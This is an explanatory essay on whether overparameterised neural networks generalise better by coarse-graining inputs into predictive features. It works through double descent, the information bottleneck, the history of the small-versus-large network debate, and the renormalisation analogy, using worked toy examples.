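# Does overparameterisation improve generalisation by coarse-graining into predictive features?

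## What overparameterisation and coarse-graining mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these numbers a little at a time until the network's outputs match a set of examples with known answers. A network is overparameterised when it has more parameters than it needs to match those examples exactly. Many successful networks have far more, and they often predict new data better than smaller networks do. This is odd, because a function flexible enough to fit any set of answers could memorise them and be useless on new data.

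One proposed explanation is that the spare capacity lets a larger network do more than store features peculiar to its training examples. On this view, the network can merge inputs into broad groups that matter for the prediction and drop the remaining detail. Physicists call such merging coarse-graining. For example, they can predict how a fluid will behave from its mass and pressure, without knowing the position of every molecule. Researchers use "overparameterised", "compressed" and even "generalise" in several senses, so testing the explanation requires some care with these terms.

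### Errors on old data and new

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the vocabulary with an example about mangoes. A buyer wants a rule that predicts from colour and softness whether a mango is good, and has tasted and labelled a few. The training error is the fraction of tasted mangoes that the rule gets wrong. The true risk is the probability that it gets the next mango wrong. Researchers can't compute the true risk directly, so they estimate it by the test error, which is the error on labelled examples kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the difference between true risk and training error.

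A rule interpolates the training data if it gets every training example right. The interpolation threshold is the size at which a growing network first learns such a rule. Test error sometimes peaks near this size and then falls again as the network grows further, a pattern known as double descent.

This assumes that the old and new mangoes are independent draws from one fixed source. If the stall switches to a variety that stays green when ripe, a rule based on colour will fail even if its test error was low, and the earlier test could not have revealed this. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, reserve the word "generalisation" for success in this harder case, where the new situation differs in kind from the training data. But the puzzle about large networks arises even when the source stays the same, and an answer for that case might not carry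 over to a changed source.

### Three ways to be overparameterised

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that overparameterisation has no agreed formal definition. The simplest approach is to compare the number of parameters, P, with the number of training examples, N. In *Double Descent Demystified*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) call a model overparameterised when P exceeds N and put the interpolation threshold at P = N. This is right for linear regression, because each example imposes one equation and P unknowns are generally enough to solve P equations.

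For other models, the parameter count can be very misleading. A stack of purely linear layers can compute exactly the same functions as a single layer, with a very different number of parameters. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) gives the extreme case of a model whose predictions depend only on the sum of its parameters, so a million parameters make it no more flexible than one would. Conversely, Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the family of curves sin(αx) has infinite capacity even though it has only one parameter, α. Capacity here means how flexibly a family of functions can fit any possible training sample. It is usually measured by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points to which the family can assign every possible pattern of yes/no labels. The number of examples is also an unreliable measure because, as *Over-parameterization* (2022) observes,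 anyone can inflate it with redundant samples.

A more direct test is whether the network can fit random labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) randomised the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. A version of the Inception image network with 1,649,402 parameters reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 9.78% on the test set, which is chance. With the true labels, and without any of the usual methods for preventing overfitting, the same network also reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on the test. So the network's capacity to memorise the whole training set did not stop it from generalising when the labels were real.

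Training may not find every fit that a network can represent. Zhang and colleagues construct a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters that can fit any labelling of n examples, each consisting of d numbers. For the CIFAR-10 training set, that is about 103,000 parameters. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measured how many examples networks can fit in practice in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* They trained a network on a small sample, then retrained it from scratch on larger ones until it could no longer reach perfect training accuracy. Networks often fit far fewer examples than they had parameters, and random labels lowered the limit further. Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, could fit more correctly labelled images than they had parameters. The number of parameters needed to fit a dataset therefore depends on the labels, the architecture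 and the training method.

A network can also be defined as overparameterised when it can store more bits of information than its training data contain. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity by training small transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, on sequences of random tokens. Random sequences contain no patterns to learn, so whatever a model retains about them is memorised. As the researchers enlarged the dataset, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

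Measures of overparameterisation can disagree widely. Suppose a transformer with one million parameters is trained on 100,000 random sequences of 64 tokens, each token drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704 bits and the dataset 70.4 million. The network has ten parameters per sequence, so it is overparameterised by the parameter count. But it can store only 3.6 million bits, about a twentieth of the dataset, so it is not overparameterised by storage, and it cannot fit these random data either.

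If the same network is trained on two million examples, each with one random yes/no label, it has half as many parameters as examples, so it is underparameterised by that count. But the labels contain only two million bits, and at 3.6 bits per parameter the network could store about 3.6 million. The 3.6 figure is not universal, however. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits per parameter using random labels and a different family of small transformers, and at that rate the labels would not fit.

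In the CIFAR-10 experiment, all three measures agree that the network was overparameterised. It had 33 parameters per image, it fitted random labels, and 50,000 labels from ten classes hold only about 166,000 bits, well within either storage estimate. The measures start to disagree closer to the boundary, or when each example contains a lot of information, as text does. Under all three, an overparameterised network has more parameters than it needs for an exact fit. Its spare capacity is the capacity beyond what it needs to store its training set, and is most naturally measured in bits.

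### Coarse-graining, measured in bits

X is the input, Y is the target to be predicted, and Z is the internal state the network computes from X, such as the activity of one of its layers. A coarse-graining is a many-to-one map from X to Z, so different inputs can produce the same state, and the differences between them are lost. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) treats coarse-graining as lossy compression and adds that the coarse description should remain predictive after most of the detail is discarded. Compression and predictiveness are better treated separately, because a network can have one without the other.

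Mutual information gives each property a number. The entropy H(X) is the average uncertainty about X in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Z. The mutual information is the reduction:

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

The mutual information I(X;Z) is the number of bits that Z reveals about X, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. A state Z is coarse when I(X;Z) is low compared with H(X), and predictive when I(Z;Y) is high. Processing X cannot add information about the target Y, so I(Z;Y) never exceeds I(X;Y). *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) uses this rule to frame the trade-off between low I(X;Z) and high I(Z;Y). This trade-off is called the information bottleneck, after *The information bottleneck method*.

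### Four random bits

Let each input be four independent fair coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s. The sixteen possible inputs are equally likely, so the input entropy H(X) is 4 bits. Let the target be the first bit. The training set contains eight of the sixteen inputs, four with target 0 and four with target 1.

A lookup table gives every input its own internal state, so I(X;Z) = 4 bits. A coarse-graining onto the first bit has only two states, and I(X;Z) = 1 bit. Both carry the full 1 bit of information about the target, because both determine the input's first bit.

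The lookup table and the coarse-graining differ on the eight unseen inputs. In the lookup table, each unseen input has its own state, with no training examples. All 2⁸ = 256 ways to fill in the missing answers are consistent with the training data, and guessing gets half the answers right on average. In the coarse-graining, every unseen input falls into a state that has four training examples, and the answer is right every time. According to Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, the main intuition in favour of compression is that fewer groups mean more data per group.

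The example also shows a limit of I(Z;Y). The lookup table scores a perfect 1 bit because mutual information measures how well Z predicts Y for an observer who already knows which target goes with which state. A learner has to learn this mapping from examples, and the lookup table gives it no basis for predicting the target for half of the inputs.

Low I(X;Z) can also be misleading. A map that sends each training input to its own label and every unseen input to 0 only memorises the training set. Yet its I(X;Z) is about 0.81 bits, lower than for the coarse-graining that works, because it sends only four of the sixteen inputs to state 1.

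| Internal state | Bits about the input | Bits about the target | Seen inputs right | Unseen inputs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 4 | 1 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 on average |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Stored training labels | 0.81 | 0.31 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues prove more generally that a cap on the features' entropy guarantees generalisation, given enough examples, if the features are fixed before seeing the data. The guarantee no longer holds if the network learns the features from the same examples. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) discusses a fix that adds a second term, which penalises the map from input to state for depending on the particular training set. This term penalises the map that stores labels, because it changes with every new sample, but not the map onto the first bit, which is the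 same whichever eight inputs were in training.

Yang and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of compression. A network can merge its inputs, or its parameters can have a short description. In the four-bit world, specifying which of the four positions to read takes 2 bits, while listing which four of the sixteen inputs go to state 1 takes about 11. The label-storing map therefore compresses the inputs more, even though its rule takes more bits to describe.

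A coarse map can also keep the wrong feature. Suppose the eight training inputs are the ones whose first two bits agree. Reading the second bit then fits the training set perfectly and keeps only 1 bit of information about the input, but it gives the wrong answer on the other eight inputs. Across all sixteen, it is right half the time and carries 0 bits about the target, so the second bit is a training-specific feature, while the first is a predictive one. Both fit the training data equally well, so which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever leads a learner to one function rather than another when both fit. A single training example in which the two bits differ would have ruled out the second bit. A representative training set rules out such features in general, because it varies along the same directions as the data to be predicted, with the same relations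 between features and target.

Real networks are harder to score than this toy example. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain that in a network without randomness, with common smooth activation functions, two different inputs almost never reach exactly the same state. The states may differ only in a distant decimal place, but mathematically they still distinguish the inputs. I(X;Z) is then constant for a finite dataset and infinite for continuous inputs, whatever the network has learned. Researchers get around this by rounding the states into bins or adding noise, so any claim that a network coarse-grains depends on the resolution they choose.

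### Three claims that need separate evidence

The explanation combines the claims that larger networks generalise better, that they coarse-grain more internally, and that they generalise better because they coarse-grain more.

Curves of test error against network size measure only performance. As Krakauer and colleagues argue for language models, good outward behaviour does not establish that a network has formed coarse internal variables, so the network's internals have to be examined too. For example, if the training set had contained all sixteen inputs, the lookup table would have performed as well as the coarse-graining, even though it has no coarse variables.

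Finding that larger networks both generalise better and coarse-grain more would not settle the causal claim either, because something else that changes with size, such as which solutions the training method favours, could produce both. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy report that when researchers retrained a network with a different activation function, it performed about as well, but the compression they had measured earlier disappeared from all but its last layer. Evidence for the causal claim has to come from interventions, such as making a network's features coarser while keeping its size fixed, then measuring whether its test error falls.

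## Small networks or large ones: the debate from the 1980s to double descent

Most of the historical evidence is about whether larger networks generalise better. From the late 1980s, researchers debated this by training networks of different sizes and comparing their errors, but they rarely measured whether the larger networks coarse-grained more.

Researchers traditionally favoured small networks. In *Fitting Elephants*, Mitra (2021) describes the old rule of thumb in statistics and physics that a model should have fewer parameters than there are measurements. The mathematician John von Neumann joked that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make its tail wiggle with a fifth.

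### The case for small networks

Eric Baum and David Haussler gave the rule a mathematical basis in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (1989). Their proof builds on the idea that a bad classifier can pass a test by luck. A classifier that gets 10% of new cases wrong has a 0.9¹⁰⁰ chance of getting 100 random examples right, or about 1 in 38,000. But among a million such classifiers, about 27 will pass on average. A network with more weights can label the same examples in more ways, so it needs more examples to rule out lucky fits.

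For a network with W weights and N units, each of which outputs only 0 or 1, Baum and Haussler proved that it is enough to have a number of examples on the order of

(W/ε) log(N/ε)

If the network gets at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of these examples right, it will almost certainly get at least 1 − ε of new cases right. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, the bound requires about 100,000 examples for a network with 10,000 weights and a 10% error rate. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) note in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* that for units with a smooth, S-shaped response, the number of examples required grows at least with the square of the number of weights, which for 10,000 weights means something like 100 million.

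Baum and Haussler also proved a partial converse. With fewer than about W/ε examples, any learning method for a network with one hidden layer will fail on some distributions of data. But this result concerns the worst distributions, which may not include photographs or speech.

If extra weights were a liability, it made sense to remove them. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla trained a network to read handwritten digits, then deleted the weights whose removal they estimated would raise the training error least. They estimated the rise from setting a weight w to zero as hw²/2, where h is the second derivative of the training error with respect to w. They reported that they could delete half the weights or more and the network would work as well or better. However, they had trained the large network first, so their result shows that a small network can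 represent a good solution, not that training a small network from scratch will find one.

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, made a more general argument. Imagine training the same kind of network on many different training sets from one source, and looking at its predictions for a single input. Leaving aside noise in the target itself, the expected squared error splits exactly into two parts:

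error = bias² + variance

The bias is the gap between the average prediction and the correct value. The variance is the average squared distance of the predictions from their average. For example, if the correct value is 10 and half the networks predict 8 while the other half predict 14, the average prediction is 11. The squared bias is 1, the variance is 9, and the expected squared error is 10.

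Geman and colleagues argued that a very flexible learner has high variance because it has so many parameters to estimate, and that reducing the variance requires a prohibitively large training set. A restricted learner has low variance but high bias if its restrictions are wrong. They concluded that the networks of their day were "largely inadequate for difficult problems" in perception, and that learning complex tasks was essentially impossible unless designers built the right biases into the machine.

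The argument for small networks assumed that variance keeps rising as a network gains parameters. Experiments on large networks could refute that assumption, but not the split of error into bias and variance, which is an identity.

### Large networks that did not overfit

Some people had already trained networks on real problems without seeing the expected overfitting. The earliest report that Caruana, Lawrence and Giles knew of when they wrote *Overfitting in Neural Nets* (2000) was a 1991 study of hand-printed letters by Gale Martin and James Pittman, who found "only marginal and inconsistent indications" that limiting capacity helped. In a 1995 list of open questions for theorists, the statistician Leo Breiman asked why heavily parameterised neural networks do not overfit the data.

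In the mid-1990s, Radford Neal offered one answer for networks trained by Bayesian methods. These methods start with a probability distribution over all settings of the weights, update it on the data, and average the predictions over the updated distribution. Neal showed that a network with random weights approaches a Gaussian process as its hidden layer grows, provided that each unit's contribution to the output shrinks to match. The output is then a sum of many small independent terms, so its values at any set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) still treats this limit as one of the main tractable models of wide networks. Since the limit is a sensible distribution over functions, Neal saw no reason to restrict a network's size just because data were scarce. But most people trained a single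 network by backpropagation, which adjusts each weight step by step to reduce the training error, and Neal's argument did not directly cover that.

In 1996, Steve Lawrence, Lee Giles and Ah Chung Tsoi trained networks with backpropagation on data generated by another network, so they knew what size was sufficient for a perfect fit. Larger networks sometimes had lower error on both the training data and new data. In a face recognition task, a network with many more parameters than training examples also generalised better than smaller ones. On the generated data, none of the networks reached the best possible solution. Some of the benefit of size may therefore have come from easier training, since backpropagation did not find the solution that a smaller network could represent.

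Caruana and colleagues ran a broader comparison on seven problems, including English pronunciation, robot arm control and steering a car from camera images. They used training sets of only 100 to 1,000 examples so that the networks could overfit. The networks had one hidden layer of 2 to 800 units, which gave them roughly 500 to 100,000 parameters. Networks that were too large did worse than smaller ones on only three of the seven problems, and the difference was so small that confirming it statistically took many trials. A network slightly too small generally did worse than one far too large.

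They also compared networks with polynomials on 21 noisy points from a sine curve. A polynomial of order 20 fitted the points well but swung widely between them. A network with 50 hidden units and 151 weights, seven times the number of points, gave a smooth fit. On a related curve with one gentle and one wiggly stretch, networks trained by conjugate gradient reached lower training error than those trained by backpropagation, a slower method, but overfitted significantly more. This difference is hard to reconcile with any account in which size alone determines how well a network generalises.

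Caruana and colleagues trained an 800-unit network to learn pronunciation and compared its predictions at each stage with those of the best smaller networks. Its predictions were closest first to those of the best 10-unit network, then the best 25-unit network, then the best 50-unit network, and so on. Stopping training at the right moment would therefore produce something like the best small network. The seven-problem comparison relied on early stopping, which halts training when error on held-out data stops improving, so it is weaker evidence for networks that fit their data exactly than it seems.

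Peter Bartlett proved in the late 1990s that the size of the weights can matter more than their number. As Caruana and colleagues summarise the result, the number of examples needed to avoid overfitting in classification grows as A²ˡ, ignoring logarithmic factors, where l is the number of layers and A limits the total size of the weights entering each unit. The formula does not include W, the number of weights. For example, duplicating every hidden unit in a two-layer network and halving every hidden unit's outgoing weights doubles the number of weights but leaves A and the network's function unchanged.

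Bartlett's bound fitted the observation that backpropagation tends to produce smaller weights than conjugate gradient does. But Zhang and colleagues point out in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, the 2021 republication of their random-label study, that the bound does not apply to networks built from rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and are now standard. They add that later versions of the bound that use other measures of weight size do not seem to explain the generalisation they observed either.

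### Early sightings of the peak

Neither side gave much attention to a third pattern that physicists had already found. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to 1989, when François Vallet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on artificial data using the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. As the number of examples grew, test error fell, rose to a peak when there were as many examples as parameters, and fell again. In 1990 Manfred Opper and colleagues proved that, for certain very large linear models, moving away from the peak in either direction improves performance.

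A small example from Rohin Shah in the Alignment Newsletter shows how bad the peak can be. The true rule adds two inputs, so the correct weights are (1, 1). One training example has input (−1, 3) and target 3, which is one too high. The other has input (0, 1) and target 0, which is one too low. With two weights and two examples, the only exact fit is (−3, 0). If the second example is removed, many settings fit the first, and the one with the minimum norm is (−0.3, 0.9). Removing half the data therefore cuts the squared distance from the correct weights by a factor of ten, from 17 to 1.7.

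By 2000 Robert Duin had found similar curves on real data by varying the number of features. In 1998 Marina Skurichina and Duin had improved a classifier at the peak by adding random features that carried no information about the target. Extra parameters can therefore help without giving a model anything new to learn. Loog and colleagues also note that support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin, showed no peak in the same experiments, so the peak depends on the learning method as well as the size of the model. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) cites this history as evidence that double descent is not unique to deep learning.

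### Past zero training error

Neyshabur and colleagues returned to the question in 2014. They trained networks with one hidden layer on small versions of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and of CIFAR-10. They used no early stopping or explicit penalty on large weights. On MNIST, with 50,000 training images, 32 hidden units (only 3,520 weights by their formula) were enough to reach zero training error. Test error kept falling as they added units beyond that, and it did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the training images.

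Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether larger networks generalised better only because they could better represent the true rule. They trained a small network, with 4 hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and changed every label that disagreed with its predictions, so that any network at least that large could represent the true rule exactly. When they trained networks on 2,000 of these relabelled images, test error still fell as the networks grew past the size needed for zero training error. It also kept falling when they randomised 5% of the labels. They concluded that the number of units did not limit overfitting, and suggested that training itself favoured low-complexity solutions.

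The random-label experiment by Zhang and colleagues then showed that a network's size reveals little about its behaviour. Their networks could also fit CIFAR-10 when the photographs, rather than the labels, were replaced with random noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, an Inception network trained with settings chosen for the true labels fitted 95.20% of random ones. The architecture, its size and the training method were the same for true and random labels. A measure of capacity that depends only on these has the same value in both cases, so it cannot explain why one network generalises and the other does not.

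Explicit regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage overfitting, did not explain why networks generalise either. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on the true ImageNet labels with all such techniques turned off, and it still classified 59.80% of new images correctly, against 0.1% for random guessing. Turning them off lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points, so they clearly helped, but changing the architecture could bring larger gains. The study's main comparison changed the labels and kept the network fixed, so it did not test whether larger networks do better.

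### Double descent

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) combined the two camps' observations in one curve and named it double descent. The small-network camp had predicted the U-shaped part below the interpolation threshold. Past the threshold, test error fell again, often below the bottom of the U.

Their clearest example used 10,000 MNIST digits and a two-layer network whose first layer was random and fixed. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model classified digits no better than chance. With enough additional features, it outperformed the best small model. They also trained every layer of a network with one hidden layer, using 4,000 digits. With ten outputs for each digit, the network had to match 40,000 numbers, and test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. Random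 forests, which average many decision trees, produced a similar curve.

Belkin and colleagues extended this count to ImageNet and estimated that a network might need a billion parameters to fit it, more than many image networks had. They suggested that the classical U-shaped curve better described those networks. The random-label result makes this doubtful, since the Inception network that fitted 95.20% of ImageNet's random labels has under 30 million parameters.

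Shah at first thought the double descent curves might come from the experimental design. For the decision trees, Belkin and colleagues had enlarged a single tree up to the threshold and then averaged several trees beyond it, and averaging is known to reduce error. For the neural networks, they had started each network below the threshold from the weights of the next smaller one, and each network above it from random weights. By Shah's reading of the graphs, accuracy at the threshold was about 80% with reused weights and 85% without them. The peak without reuse was small enough that he thought it might be noise. Shah made a similar complaint about the random-feature model, where the minimum-norm rule only takes effect past the threshold. That complaint is weaker, because the same rule applies on both sides and makes no difference below the threshold, where there is only one best fit.

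Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues changed Shah's mind with *Deep Double Descent* (2019). They varied the width of ResNet18, a common image network, up to its standard size, and trained each version identically for 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10. With 15% of the training labels changed at random, test error fell as width increased, rose to a peak around the interpolation threshold, and fell again. Without the added noise, CIFAR-10 showed only a plateau, but CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, still showed a peak, as did transformers trained to translate German into English.

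Nakkiran and colleagues also found that moving the threshold moved the peak. Adding label noise makes a training set harder to fit, and so does data augmentation, which supplies altered copies of each image. Both shifted the peak towards larger networks. To describe such shifts, they defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches roughly zero training error. Unlike a parameter count, this number rises with longer training, so they expected double descent within a single training run. They found that a large network trained on noisy labels did get better, then worse, then better again.

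More data could also hurt. For some transformer sizes, training on 18,000 sentence pairs gave worse translations than training on 4,000, because the larger set raised the threshold to the size of the network.

These results only partly reflect ordinary practice. Nakkiran and colleagues saw the strongest peaks with label noise, and stopping training at the best moment removed most of the effects, although ResNets on CIFAR-100 kept their peak. This helps explain why the curve went unnoticed for so long. Belkin told Communications of the ACM that people were "kind of aware" of two regimes, but that regularisation and early stopping mix them up. The peak is also narrow, so a researcher who tries only a few sizes can miss it. This might be why Neyshabur and colleagues saw no peak, although they also used only 5% label noise, compared with 10–20% in many later experiments. *Not All Explanations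 for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that double descent is generally absent from studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size.

### What each camp got right

The small-network camp was right that extra parameters can hurt, especially near the interpolation threshold and with noisy labels. Geman and colleagues were also right that learning needs a bias. Neyshabur and colleagues remark that the vast majority of the exact fits available to a large network would overfit badly, so something has to steer training away from them. Designers supply some of that bias, as Geman and colleagues said they must, for example by building the structure of images into convolutional networks.

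Advocates of large networks were right that the bias does not have to come from keeping the network small, and that parameter count is a poor measure of how much a network will overfit. But *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out that lower test error in a larger network does not show whether its variance fell. Total error can fall while variance rises, so researchers have to measure bias and variance separately.

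The historical record therefore shows that large networks can generalise well even after fitting their training data exactly, but not why they do. The second descent could occur because training selects simple functions when many fit the data, or because spare capacity leaves room for coarser features. Both explanations predict falling test error, and none of these experiments measured whether the hidden layers were discarding detail. Nakkiran and colleagues called the mechanism in deep networks an important open question, and it was still open in late 2026. Huang and Deng describe the theory of how large networks generalise as incomplete, and new work such as *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) was still appearing in November.

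## The case that spare capacity lets a network coarse-grain

The coarse-graining explanation offers a reason why a network might need more capacity than its training set takes up. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

1. A small network uses nearly all its capacity to fit its training examples one by one.
2. A larger network can fit the same examples and use the capacity left over to form alternative features.
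3. Some pressure in training favours features that merge many examples over features that each serve only one.
4. Features that merge many training examples also predict new data.

Premises 1 and 3 are empirical claims about training. Premise 2 is partly true by definition, but whether a network uses its spare capacity to form other features is an empirical question. Premise 4 is an empirical claim about the data, and it can fail if the training set is unrepresentative.

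Some people who make this argument informally also use it to explain why small networks once seemed the only safe choice. On their account, researchers hoped that limiting the number of parameters would force networks to generalise. But a network must first reduce its training error, and small networks used up their capacity on memorising, which left none for finding solutions that might generalise. Researchers then saw the memorisation and cut the number of parameters further, which made the problem worse.

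Suppose a lookup table for 1,000 training labels takes 1,000 bits to store, while the rule behind the labels takes only 50. A network with room for 1,000 bits could fill up with the table and have no room left to build the rule. A network with room for 1,500 bits could hold both and later drop the table. But a network with room for only 600 bits can't hold the table, so it can fit the data only by finding the rule. This is why some researchers argue that limited capacity, rather than spare capacity, forces a network to abstract.

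Premise 1 also depends on networks memorising first and finding patterns later. The pronunciation experiment by Caruana and colleagues suggests the opposite order, since their large network resembled the smallest networks early in training.

### How a shared feature could displace memorised ones

A common pressure in training is a penalty on the sum of squared weights. A simple case shows how this penalty could favour merging. Eight training examples all have the target 1. Each example activates one feature of its own and one feature that all eight share, and the output is the sum of the weights on the active features.

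A network that memorises puts a weight of 1 on each of the eight individual features, so its squared weights add up to 8. A network that uses only the shared feature needs a single weight of 1, for a total of 1. The minimum-norm solution puts a weight of 8/9 on the shared feature and 1/9 on each of the others, for a total of about 0.89. A new example that activates only the shared feature gets an output of 8/9, close to the correct answer. The penalty on squared weights can shift weight onto the shared feature only if the network has room for that feature.

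However, the penalty doesn't favour predictive features over training-specific ones. If a second feature is also active in all eight training examples but is unrelated to the target outside the training set, the minimum-norm solution gives both shared features the same weight, about 0.47. Premise 3 can therefore hold while premise 4 fails.

### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck gives a precise account of which details a network should discard. *The information bottleneck method* looks for the map from the input X to the internal state Z that minimises

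I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y)

The objective penalises information about the input and rewards information about the target Y, with β setting the weight on each bit about Y. At β = 0 only the penalty remains, so the best map sends every input to the same state. As β grows, the best map keeps finer distinctions between inputs.

In the four-bit world, where the target is the first bit, a single state for all inputs scores 0, the first bit scores 1 − β, and the lookup table scores 4 − β. Lower is better, so the single state is best when β is below 1 and the first bit is best when β is above 1. The lookup table is never best, because its three extra bits raise the score without adding information about the target.

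The target alone determines which details are relevant. A transcript of a speech recording contains far less information than the sound wave and keeps all the words, but it would be poor for identifying the speaker. In general, the best map merges inputs that imply the same probabilities for the target. Finding it requires knowing these probabilities, which the method assumes are known, whereas a network has only its training examples.

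Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied the idea to the layers of a network and asked what happens with a finite sample. If Z has K possible states and the target has M classes, then n examples are enough to estimate I(Z;Y) to within an error on the order of

KM/√n

K is roughly 2 to the power I(X;Z), so each extra bit that Z keeps about the input doubles K, and the same guarantee then requires four times as many examples. In the four-bit world, the lookup table has 16 states and the first bit has 2. The lookup table therefore has eight times as many states and needs 64 times as many examples as the first bit for the same guarantee.

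Tishby and Zaslavsky overstated their result when they concluded that "Compression is thus necessary for generalization". Their formula gives only an upper limit on the error, and the error can be small even when that limit is high. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) proves a bound that also covers features learned from the training data, and describes controlling I(X;Z) as one way to control performance, though not a necessary one. The theory didn't require spare capacity either. Tishby and Zaslavsky thought an ideal network would have as few layers and units as possible, and they saw no reason to believe that existing training methods would reach the best trade-off.

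Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, argued that ordinary training makes a network compress its input. They trained small networks on a yes/no task with 12 binary inputs, which allow 4,096 patterns. They sorted each unit's activity into one of 30 bins and measured how much information each layer held about the input and the target. The layers gained information about the target in the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over the thousands of passes that followed.

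Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the fall in I(X;Z) to noise in training. Training estimates the best direction for each step from a small batch of examples, so every step includes some noise. At first, the batches mostly agreed on the direction. After about 350 passes through the data, the noise dominated, and the weights wandered among settings that kept the training error low. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this wandering maximises the remaining uncertainty about the input, H(X|Z), and therefore lowers I(X;Z). If they were right, gradient noise would supply the pressure that premise 3 requires.

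But two of their results count against the larger argument. They reported that "Adding extra width does not help", and that a first hidden layer as wide as the input kept all the information about it. Extra layers did help a great deal. A network with six hidden layers captured all the relevant information within 400 passes, while a network with one hidden layer still did poorly after 10,000.

The second result is that the effect of compression depended on the amount of training data. When they trained on 85% of the patterns, information about the target mostly rose during compression. When they trained on 5%, compression destroyed information about the target. The layer widths they list imply only a few hundred weights, against about 3,500 training examples in the larger set and 205 in the smaller. By parameter count, compression helped when the network was underparameterised and hurt when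 it was overparameterised. The network was the same size in both cases, so spare capacity probably didn't cause the harm, but it didn't prevent it either. The likely cause is that the small sample was a poor guide to what mattered for predicting the target.

The compression phase may not be general. *The learning phases in NN* (2022) cites later work that found this phase was unnecessary for generalisation or was often absent.

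### The analogy with renormalisation

Physicists have a systematic method of coarse-graining called renormalisation. They use it on systems such as magnets, which they model as a grid of tiny spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. The method has three steps:

1. Group the spins into small blocks and replace each block with a single new spin.
2. Work out how strongly the new spins must interact to preserve the magnet's large-scale behaviour.
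3. Treat the new spins as the original ones and repeat.

Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, illustrate this with a single line of spins. Removing every second spin changes the strength of the interaction between neighbours from J to J′, where

tanh J′ = (tanh J)²

The correlation between neighbouring spins is tanh J, and the correlation between spins two places apart, which have now become neighbours, is its square. Starting from J = 1, the interaction falls to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01 in four rounds, so at a large enough scale the spins look independent.

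Repeated coarse-graining also sorts details by importance. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) gives a toy model of images whose parameters, numbered from 0, describe finer and finer variations in brightness. Averaging the image over blocks of b × b pixels multiplies parameter i by b²⁻²ⁱ. With 2 × 2 blocks, each round multiplies parameter 0 by four, leaves parameter 1 unchanged and divides parameter 2 by four. After five rounds, parameter 2 has shrunk by a factor of about a thousand. Physicists call parameters that grow "relevant" and parameters that shrink "irrelevant".

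In the analogy, each layer of a deep network performs one round of renormalisation. Mehta and Schwab showed that the equations match for stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines, which are networks that learn to reproduce the probabilities of their data instead of predicting a label. They then trained a stack on simulated magnets with 1,600 spins, using layers of 400, 100 and 25 units. Although the network had no information about which spins were neighbours, each unit came to depend mainly on a compact patch of spins, and the patches grew from layer to layer, much as in renormalisation.

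Mehta and Schwab's network is a good example of a network learning to coarse-grain, but not of spare capacity causing it. Each layer had only a quarter as many units as the one below, so the network had to compress. Mehta and Schwab also penalised the weights strongly enough to prevent all-to-all connections between units.

The match between the equations does not by itself show that a network performs renormalisation. *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng, 2019) gives examples that satisfy the same equations but perform no renormalisation. It also reports that when similar networks were trained on data about magnets, the patterns they generated matched those produced by renormalisation at the largest scales but differed at smaller ones.

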